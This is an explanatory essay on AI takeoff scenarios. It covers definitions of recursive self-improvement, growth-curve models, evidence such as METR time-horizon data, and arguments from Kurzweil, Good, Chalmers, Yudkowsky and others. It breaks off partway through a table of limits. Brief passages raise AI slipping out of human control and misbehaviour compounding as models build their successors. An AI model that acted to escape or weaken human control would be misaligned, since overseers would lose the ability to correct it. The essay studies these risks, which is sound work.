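# Technological takeoff: the evidence for optimistic and sceptical scenarios

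## What a takeoff is and what evidence about one would look like

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The word also refers to the speed of that change. Most accounts of a fast takeoff start from a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of "the Singularity", and a technological singularity has since come to mean a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Some people expect a positive singularity, meaning one that goes well for humanity.

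Others look at the same AI systems and expect rapid but ordinary change. They think that research will get harder as the easy discoveries run out, that chips and electricity will stay scarce, and that firms and governments will take years to adopt what laboratories produce. The disagreement is hard for outsiders to follow because people often use "takeoff" and "singularity" to refer to several predictions at once.

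### Four separate claims

Someone who expects a positive singularity usually holds all of the following:

1. AI will help to build AI.
2. That help will make AI progress accelerate.
3. The wider world will change as fast as AI does.
4. The result will be good.

AI already helps to build AI. *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic in 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity.

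If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then got no better at helping, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement must make the next one easier by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, therefore does not count gains over a few generations of systems as proof of sustained acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

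A sceptic about acceleration may still have to expect upheaval. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

The rest of the world may not keep pace with AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in its model needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore advance quickly in software and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, but slowly in messier work. Anthropic expects fast progress but concedes much of this point, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or let a country hold an election before its constitution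 allows.

Growth curves cannot show whether a takeoff will turn out well. Favaro and Clark think that capable models might find new ways to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, but also that the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as models build their successors. Speed mostly counts against a good outcome. Ord argues that bigger jumps between one model and the next would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. A stronger case for acceleration therefore makes it harder for someone defending a positive singularity to argue that the outcome will be good.

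Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, but today's AI still spreads widely and changes a great deal. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. They think Anthropic's evidence points to this future. AI systems build their own successors only in the third.

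### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the confusion between "AI helps to build AI" and "AI progress will accelerate" comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, list three ways people use it. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make the percentage rate of growth keep rising. Favaro and Clark use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. The METR researchers decided to stop using the phrase in a technical sense.

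RSI has long existed under its loosest definition, which Cunningham and colleagues remark would fit almost any technology in history, but Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" under the strictest. These positions are compatible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Clark believes that the prosaic kind has begun at Anthropic, though he calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and he puts the chance of the maximalist kind by the end of 2028 at 60%.

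The word "self" is also misleading, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, whether through better code and chip designs, better training data or a division of labour among many AI agents. The online post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy RSI" when AI researchers replace human ones and build new systems, and "hard RSI" when an AI remakes itself while keeping its memories and goals. Even a good objection to hard RSI does not count against easy RSI.

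"Intelligence explosion" also has conflicting definitions. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) told its participants that an explosion results in exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues define one as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. An explosion may already be under way by the first definition but will probably never happen by the second.

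A cleaner definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is that AI contributes to making more capable AI, which then contributes more, at whatever speed. An intelligence explosion is then RSI strong enough to make progress accelerate sharply, and whether RSI is that strong is a question about growth.

### Linear, exponential and faster

Let A be some measure of AI capability. Many models of the feedback loop use a single rule:

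rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A feeds into further gains. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but much of the literature needs that letter for the returns to research, a different quantity.)

If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage of A. If p is 1, the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, which is super-exponential growth. Under this rule, such growth is also hyperbolic, meaning that A would reach infinity at a definite date.

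Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.1, so that every version begins by growing at 10% a year:

| Growth | Rate of change | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3 |
| Between linear and exponential (p = ½) | 0.1 × √A | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 0.1 × A | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.4 |
| Super-exponential, never infinite | 0.1 × A × (1 + ln A) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | about 595 |
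| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 0.1 × A² | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | none: infinite at year 10 |

The hyperbolic row reaches infinity because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and the infinite series adds up to ten years.

The row above it does not follow the power rule. Ord's paper shows that growth can be super-exponential for ever without reaching infinity at any date, a possibility that the power rule leaves out. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would stay finite at every date, though a reader of the economic models might take the growth for hyperbolic. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most associated with the technological singularity, preferred a formula of this milder kind. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to see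 how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

These curves can be hard to identify in real data. At year 5 the exponential is at 1.65 and the hyperbola at 2.00, a gap that a rough measurement could easily miss. The shape of a curve also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI is growing exponentially therefore means little unless the scale is given.

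### Why real curves bend

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Chips, energy, training data or the time that experiments need would run out first. The date at which a formula goes to infinity is therefore best read as a limit on where the formula applies. Physicists treat singularities in their equations similarly, as signs that some effect they left out must take over before that point. A hyperbola could still describe a real process well for a while, and if capability rose a thousandfold in that time, the formula's eventual failure would offer little reassurance.

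Some measures can go to infinity even when the underlying improvement is finite. If a machine stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only rises to 100%.

Exponential growth usually ends in an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and then levels off at a ceiling. The simplest version multiplies the exponential rule by a brake:

rate of change of A = k × A × (1 − A/K)

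Here K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000 and A starts at 1, the brake at first removes 0.1% of the growth, too little to notice. When a pure exponential has reached 100, the S-curve is at 91. Its yearly gains keep increasing until the inflection point at 500, half the ceiling, and then shrink. With a ceiling of 10,000, the early stretch would look almost the same. So knowing that every exponential ends doesn't help predict when one will.

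### What counts as a test

Grounding a scenario in evidence means identifying an assumption it depends on, deriving a prediction that differs from those of rival scenarios, and checking whether that prediction holds. Much of the evidence people cite in this debate doesn't distinguish between scenarios. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, but both an optimist and someone who expects every gain to run into harder problems would predict that.

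A good fit to past data is not enough either. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve instead to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, though they caution that the two fits minimise different kinds of error. They also say that data alone cannot rule out either shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four shapes and likewise found that the forecast depended heavily on the shape and that the data gave little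 basis for choosing one.

The two curves did predict different futures. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when it passes the inflection point, so horizons could at most double from their level of June 2025. Anthropic gives a horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. For 12 hours to fit under the ceiling, the curve would have had to be at six hours or more in June 2025, and the models of that time were nowhere near that level. The newer results rule out that S-curve, but the trend could still bend later. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that exponentials do turn into S-curves, but not necessarily at the moment someone is analysing them. He advises studying the process behind a trend, as an epidemiologist asks how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still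 catch it.

Cunningham and colleagues attempt this for AI research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which in the power rule means asking whether p is above 1. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks. From rough estimates of the other links in the loop, they calculate that for that to happen, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point. To reach 15%, the staff would have had to report a roughly tenfold gain.

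This is a proper test because it could have supported either side, and for now it favours the gradualists. It is imprecise, though, because the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, is probably too high, and comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. More important, 9% is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

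Ord points out that even a better measurement of p today would not settle whether growth ever runs away, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against one, but neither is proof. When p is close to 1, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. Ord would therefore also track how p changes over time and how much developers can shorten each cycle of the loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* recommends that researchers measure the gains from one generation of systems to the next, the resources each generation consumes, and whether its gains carry over to fields other than AI research.

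## The optimistic case from accelerating evolution

The most ambitious argument for a positive singularity holds that evolution has been speeding up since life began, that technology continued the acceleration, and that AI is the next stage. If so, a takeoff would need no special explanation, and anyone who expects such an old trend to stop would bear the burden of proof. The writers who develop this argument disagree about what drives the acceleration, and one of them, Susan Blackmore, does not expect it to benefit people.

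### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. His law starts from a feedback in which each stage of evolution produces methods that speed up the next. He calls this "indirection" in a shorter statement of the idea, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. DNA gave early life a reliable record of what had worked, which made later biological experiments faster. Once the basic body plans of animals had evolved, later changes could concentrate on organs such as the brain. Brains and hands then produced technology, and people now use computers to design better computers.

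If each stage provides better tools for the next, the stages should get shorter, and Kurzweil thinks they have. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. By AD 1000, a fundamental change of technical method, which he calls a paradigm shift, took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. If it kept doubling every decade, the 21st century would bring about 14,800 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he also expected the doubling time to shrink. The physicist Theodore Modis, among others, disputes this reading of history.

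Kurzweil argues that when one technology levels off, inventors switch to another, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. This is his reply to the objection that exponential growth uses up the resources it depends on, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until food and space ran short. He accepts that any single technology has such a limit, and expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019. But computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to follow.

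Kurzweil argues that a successor will always appear because an evolutionary process draws on the tools it has already built and the variety of its surroundings, neither of which runs out. For technology, that variety comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. This explains why people will keep looking for new methods, but not why they will find one in time. Four successful transitions in one industry are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for a general law.

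### Why Kurzweil's curve stays finite

Kurzweil's singularity is not a point where anything becomes infinite. It is a nearly vertical stretch of the curve, too steep for people with unaided brains to follow. His model of computing shows how he gets there. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys:

V = c₁ × W

rate of change of W = c₂ × V

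Better knowledge gives better computers, which produce more knowledge. Putting the first line into the second makes the growth of W proportional to W, which is ordinary exponential growth (p = 1 in the power rule of the previous section). Kurzweil's data called for something faster. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which also grows exponentially because cheaper and better computers attract more money:

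rate of change of W = c₂ × N × V

The percentage growth rate of knowledge (W) is now proportional to spending (N). If knowledge initially grows at 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, the growth rate reaches 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty. Kurzweil calls this doubly exponential growth. Although the growth rate keeps rising, W is finite at every date.

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, also considers curves that do reach infinity, such as the hyperbola. He rejects them because he doubts that infinite knowledge is possible in a finite world, and because he thinks past trends fit a double exponential.

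He then offers a second derivation, based on networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking system, had proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. Kurzweil thought this too generous. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. He assumed instead that its value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. Applied to knowledge, that gives:

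rate of change of W = W + W × ln W

This rule differs only in pace from the one behind the "super-exponential, never infinite" row in the previous section's table. If the square from Metcalfe's law replaced the logarithm, W would reach infinity at a finite date. So whether Kurzweil's curve stays finite depends on a judgement about how much people gain from a larger network.

His reasons for that judgement are weaker than they look. A double exponential would also outgrow any finite supply of matter and energy, though later, and Kurzweil expects physical limits to matter within a couple of centuries. In the spending model, all of the extra acceleration comes from spending, N, which Kurzweil assumes grows exponentially. If spending levelled off, growth would fall back to an ordinary exponential. Even that assumes each unit of computing yields as much new knowledge late in the process as early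 on, because the equations contain no term for rising difficulty.

Kurzweil expects a good outcome because people will merge with their machines; nothing in the mathematics guarantees one. He expects the new intelligence to derive from the design of the human brain, so that civilisation would remain human even when most of its thinking was not biological. Superhuman intelligences would, with trivial effort, act as "transcendent servants" to people who declined to merge. Yet he also predicts that progress will "literally get out of our control", so his reassurance depends on the machines being, in some sense, us. AI developers have not taken the route he found most compelling, scanning a brain and copying its design. Today's leading systems learn largely from human writing, which ties them to humanity more loosely.

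### Blackmore's third replicator

Kurzweil treats genes and technology as stages of one process but says little about the mechanism they share. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) argues in *Temes* that this mechanism is copying. If copies of information vary and only some survive to be copied again, natural selection produces new designs without a designer. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "replicator" for this kind of information. Genes are the first replicator. In 1976 Dawkins proposed a second, memes, which are whatever people copy when they imitate each other, such as a song, a belief or a way of making tools.

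Blackmore adds that the products of one replicator can start copying another. Genes built animals, and one of them, an ape, became good enough at imitation to pass on sounds and skills. Memes then competed for room in its brain, which in her view is why human brains grew so large. Much later, human culture produced computers, which can copy, vary and select digital information. Her examples in 2010 included programs that recombined old texts into new essays, and search engines that selected which pages to show. She called this third replicator "temes" and later changed the name to "tremes".

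Digital copying could speed up evolution because it loses little information. *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) contrasts copying a product with copying the instructions for making it. Someone who learns a song by ear copies one performance, mistakes included. A download comes from a stored original, so damage to one copy does not spread to the next. Genes have the same advantage, since children do not inherit a parent's injured hand. Useful changes therefore survive and accumulate more reliably.

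It is less clear that a third replicator already exists. In a 2010 reply to a reader, Blackmore agreed that people still wanted and chose the information, and said the crucial step would come when artificial systems ran searches for their own purposes. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014), she did not know whether any digital information was yet being copied, varied and selected without human help. By 2024 she saw the growth of AI as a sign of increasing independence. But as long as people decide which programs and models survive, digital information is arguably still a kind of meme. Many researchers on cultural evolution also deny that memes are replicators.

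Blackmore's work supports the optimist's case for continuity and speed, but not for a good outcome for people. A replicator spreads because it is good at getting copied, whether or not it helps whoever does the copying. She compares humanity's possible future to that of mitochondria, once free-living cells that larger cells absorbed and now rely on for energy. In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) flatly denies that people can insist that the new machines look after them. In 2010 she had left readers to decide whether the transition was a tragedy or a beautiful story.

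### Heylighen's global brain

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2008), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives optimists a reason to think that selection favours cooperation. He describes evolution as learning by trial and error. Selection removes what fails, so the survivors carry more and more information about what works. Competition also rewards anyone who gets more output from the same input. Heylighen calls this trend towards greater efficiency "ephemeralization", a term he takes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. The trend reinforces itself because better tools free time and resources for inventing the next ones. He estimates that a letter carried by a horseback courier moved information at about 0.03 bits a second. Fibre-optic cables carry billions of bits a second, a roughly 100-billion-fold increase in 200 years.

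As goods and messages travel more easily, people get in each other's way more often. Heylighen calls the resulting waste "social friction" and argues that selection reduces it too. For instance, two cars that meet at a narrow crossing can block each other until a simple priority rule lets both through.

Often nobody has to plan the cooperation. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, which makes crossing easier for the next animal, and enough crossings make a path. Biologists call this stigmergy, in which one agent's change to the shared surroundings prompts others to act in ways that help everyone. Similarly, strangers improve each other's sentences on Wikipedia without meeting. People also link to web pages they find useful, and because Google's ranking counts the links, others find those pages sooner.

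Heylighen expects the internet to go from carrying such interactions to coordinating them. Useful connections would grow stronger and useless ones weaker, as connections between neurons do, until people and machines together formed a "global brain". Extrapolating hyperbolic growth would put a singularity around 2040. Heylighen, who calls himself more cautious than Kurzweil, takes that date as a sign that a new level of organisation will emerge, just as multicellular organisms emerged when single cells combined.

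Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, expects a global intelligence to aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. It would be spread across all people and their devices, with no single AI at the centre. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen uses a computer model to describe the mechanism. Problems and opportunities travel between agents along links, and a link gets stronger whenever the agents benefit from what arrives along it. A network that learned this way would come to serve its users because it would strengthen the links that benefit them.

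That is a more specific reason for optimism than Kurzweil gives, but real networks can record what people choose more easily than they can measure what benefits them. Heylighen concedes something similar when he lists "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality among the main dangers. The others are cascading failures, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a backlash against rapid change.

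Less friction also does not always mean that both sides gain. In one of his own examples, a rabbit starts a burrow beside an ant nest, the ants keep undoing its work, and the rabbit eventually digs somewhere else. That conflict ends because the weaker party leaves, but people in conflict with far more capable machines might have nowhere else to go.

### Goertzel's positive singularity

In 2006, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", in which he said it would take ten years if people really tried. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference three years later that he now gave himself seven years.

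Goertzel's appeal for programmers fits his view that the date of takeoff depends on whether somebody pays for the right system and builds it. In Kurzweil's account, the date follows from a smooth trend produced by many competing inventors. If the date depends on effort, people can also choose to postpone it, which the law of accelerating returns leaves little room for. Goertzel also thought Kurzweil was too confident. According to a summary by Martin Proulx (2007), he wanted confidence intervals on Kurzweil's predictions and preferred to lay out a range of scenarios, from steady progress and dead ends to several kinds of singularity.

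The ten years ended in 2016. The missed date doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast depended on people really trying. But that condition also makes it nearly untestable, since any delay can be blamed on a lack of effort. A test would require defining in advance how much money and how many people count as really trying. Goertzel has since given dates that are easier to check. Al-Sibai, in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, reports that in 2024 Goertzel thought human-level AI was most likely in 2029 or 2030 and possible in 2027. He expected radically superhuman AI within a few years of that, unless the AI held back its own development out of caution.

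Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, disputes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that superhuman AI would very probably be disastrous unless its makers met strict conditions. He thinks they show that catastrophe is possible and then write as though it were likely. He also objects that they picture an AI as a reward-maximiser, which pursues the highest score on some goal even if the goal is as foolish as filling the universe with paperclips. Goertzel prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself in close contact with a changing environment. He argues that the dangers seem smaller when AI is viewed this way.

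His proposals for building AI also involve close contact with people. One was to put talking parrots into the virtual world Second Life, where they would learn language from thousands of human users. Close contact does not by itself guarantee a good outcome, however, and he thought "AI Big Brother" was one of two scenarios this route might lead to.

An AI open-ended enough to outgrow a bad goal could also outgrow a good one. Developers also train many of today's systems partly by rewarding them, so the worry about reward-maximisers remains. Goertzel's reply therefore weakens the case for expecting disaster more than it supports a case for expecting benevolence. He concludes that the future is "wide-open, complex and uncertain". Researchers need experiments to find out how stable the aims of real AI systems are.

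### What the optimistic case assumes

Kurzweil, Heylighen and Goertzel have different theories, but the optimistic case their work supports depends on the same claims being true. Blackmore accepts much of the evolutionary argument but rejects the idea that the process will benefit people.

1. Change has accelerated from the first cells to modern technology, and the pattern does not come merely from the choice of which events to count.
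2. Biology, culture and technology evolve in similar enough ways for the history of one to be a guide to the future of another.
3. People and machines copy ideas accurately enough, and select among them well enough, for improvements to accumulate.
4. Each generation of tools speeds up the next by more than rising difficulty slows it down.
5. When one method reaches its limit, inventors find another in time to keep progress going.
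6. Money, energy and materials do not run short before AI has gone far beyond human ability.
7. Machines can take over the inventive work of producing new ideas and judging which to keep.
8. New capabilities spread through the world almost as fast as they appear.
9. The ideas and tools that win the competition to spread mostly benefit people.
10. AI systems keep aims that are good for people as they become more capable.

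## The case for an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on fewer assumptions than the optimistic case. It requires only a strong enough feedback loop between AI and AI research, and doesn't depend on a law of accelerating evolution or on any claim about the outcome.

### Good's argument and its hidden premises

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough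 to tell people how to keep it under control, but nothing in his argument shows that it would be.

The claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on several unstated premises. Each improvement has to help enough with the next, because a machine could be better than its designers at designing machines and still get stuck after one small improvement. The machine needs chips, experiments and time as well as ideas. Minds much better than human ones also have to be possible.

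Good assumed more than his argument needed, because an AI that was excellent at AI research but poor at charming people could still start the loop. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that natural selection produced human minds although it cannot write a computer science paper. An AI's weakness at an ordinary human task therefore counts against an explosion only if AI research depends on that task.

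### Solomonoff's example

The simplest numerical version of the argument is about the speed of computers. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double it, and that AI systems take over the research. These systems run on the computers they are improving. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, and the following two years' worth in six months:

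2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) credits the idea to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and this short version of it to a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky no longer endorses arguments from hardware trends.

The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is slower and includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and AI together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be yearly spending on AI researchers:

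rate of change of c = R × x

rate of change of x = A × c × x

Solomonoff's model assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when human computer scientists do all the research. A community twice that size would need only two years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, research capacity in the model becomes infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the added research keeps making computing cheaper and the same money then buys more research.

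Solomonoff expected at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years, though he did not take the infinity literally. He also identified the weakest assumption, which is that inventors will keep finding new technologies that make computing cheaper. For those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Kurzweil's law shares this assumption.

Both calculations assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research and that chip research needs only thinking. The online post *Sustained Strong Recursion* guesses that much faster computers would barely help Intel's engineers, who might double the number of transistors on a chip in 17 months instead of 18. Speeding up the engineers' minds would help far more, but the test chips and the factories would take as long as before.

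### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, a philosopher, broke Good's paragraph into premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject:

1. AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries.
2. AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. Within further decades will come AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

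All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, shortage or deliberate decision stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He supports the second by arguing that developers can usually improve whatever method works first. Copying a brain in software might be an exception, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He expected developers to be able to extend other methods, including machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems.

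The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

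Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. But an example from the start of a field is weak evidence about the hundredth improvement in it, when the easy ideas have gone. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles built into the loop. In a later reply to commentators, he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the thesis.

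"Proportionate" is also hard to define without a scale for intelligence. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, challenges Good's argument with the chess programs from the first section, which needed exponentially growing computing power to gain Elo points steadily. But whether the gain is steady depends on the scale, and Chalmers concedes that rescaling can make his argument fail. Measuring how long the next improvement takes avoids this problem.

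An explosion could also be confined to narrow capabilities. For example, AI systems might use their programming skill to become much better programmers while barely improving at making peace. But Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or the AI systems themselves may decide not to build successors.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky treats the proportionality thesis as a question about how much intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

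In the Chicago reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round adds.

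For AI, Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each step forward takes exponentially more work, and self-improvement peters out.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that world output would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI rewrites its software or rents more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

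His main evidence for a high return is human evolution. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each step had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer.

Yudkowsky also draws on the size of the human brain, which is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work on less food. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better mental "algorithms" made extra brain tissue more valuable.

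Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, and *Homo erectus* did not use its intelligence to design its successor. An AI would, so each gain in its intelligence would help produce the next. Yudkowsky argues that if steady selection pressure produced steady gains in human ancestors, pressure that increases with each gain should produce accelerating gains in AI.

The fossil record is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Nobody knows how much intelligence each interval added, and natural selection may have increasingly favoured brain improvements, so later intervals may have involved more selection for intelligence than earlier ones of the same length. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading throughout a species, so brain evolution would have stalled if the advantage from each improvement had fallen sharply. But this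 advantage is reproductive, and he grants that a tiny gain in intelligence might bring a disproportionately large reproductive advantage if everyone wants the cleverest mate.

Humans may also owe their lead over chimpanzees mostly to language, which lets them pool knowledge. If language is a threshold that a species can cross only once, the human lead is no guide to what further intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky suggests that humans have barely crossed it, because they cannot copy a skill from one head to another as AI systems could. He also gives the counter-argument that the first small amount of sharing may bring most of the benefit.

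### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued more broadly from culture in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence, and that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had little to work with. In his view, most of our intelligence is in our civilisation's books, tools and institutions. He argued that civilisation has long been improving itself, but progress has been roughly linear because whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

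In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky tests arguments against an intelligence explosion by asking whether they would also prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have an environment too, and the cleverest of them do not build rockets, but neither fact limits humans. Likewise, human geniuses have much the same brains as everyone else, so their limits are weak evidence about a different kind of mind. No human could have reinvented the game of Go alone and then beaten its masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself.

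This is a good answer to the claim that no single mind could far outdo present human ability, but a weaker one to the point about bottlenecks. AlphaGo Zero could practise as fast as its chips allowed because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas an AI researcher has to wait for training runs. Yudkowsky allows for some of this, saying that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. He also cites the exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that progress is linear, but steady exponential growth fits his own "combustion" case better than it fits an explosion.

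### Loosemore and Goertzel's list of limits

An essay that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore wrote with Goertzel takes the possible bottlenecks one at a time. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, starts from a human-level AI that understands its own design and counts a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human level as an explosion. All but the last of these limits come from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

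| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Slow economic growth or scarce investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI, if only to beat their rivals. |
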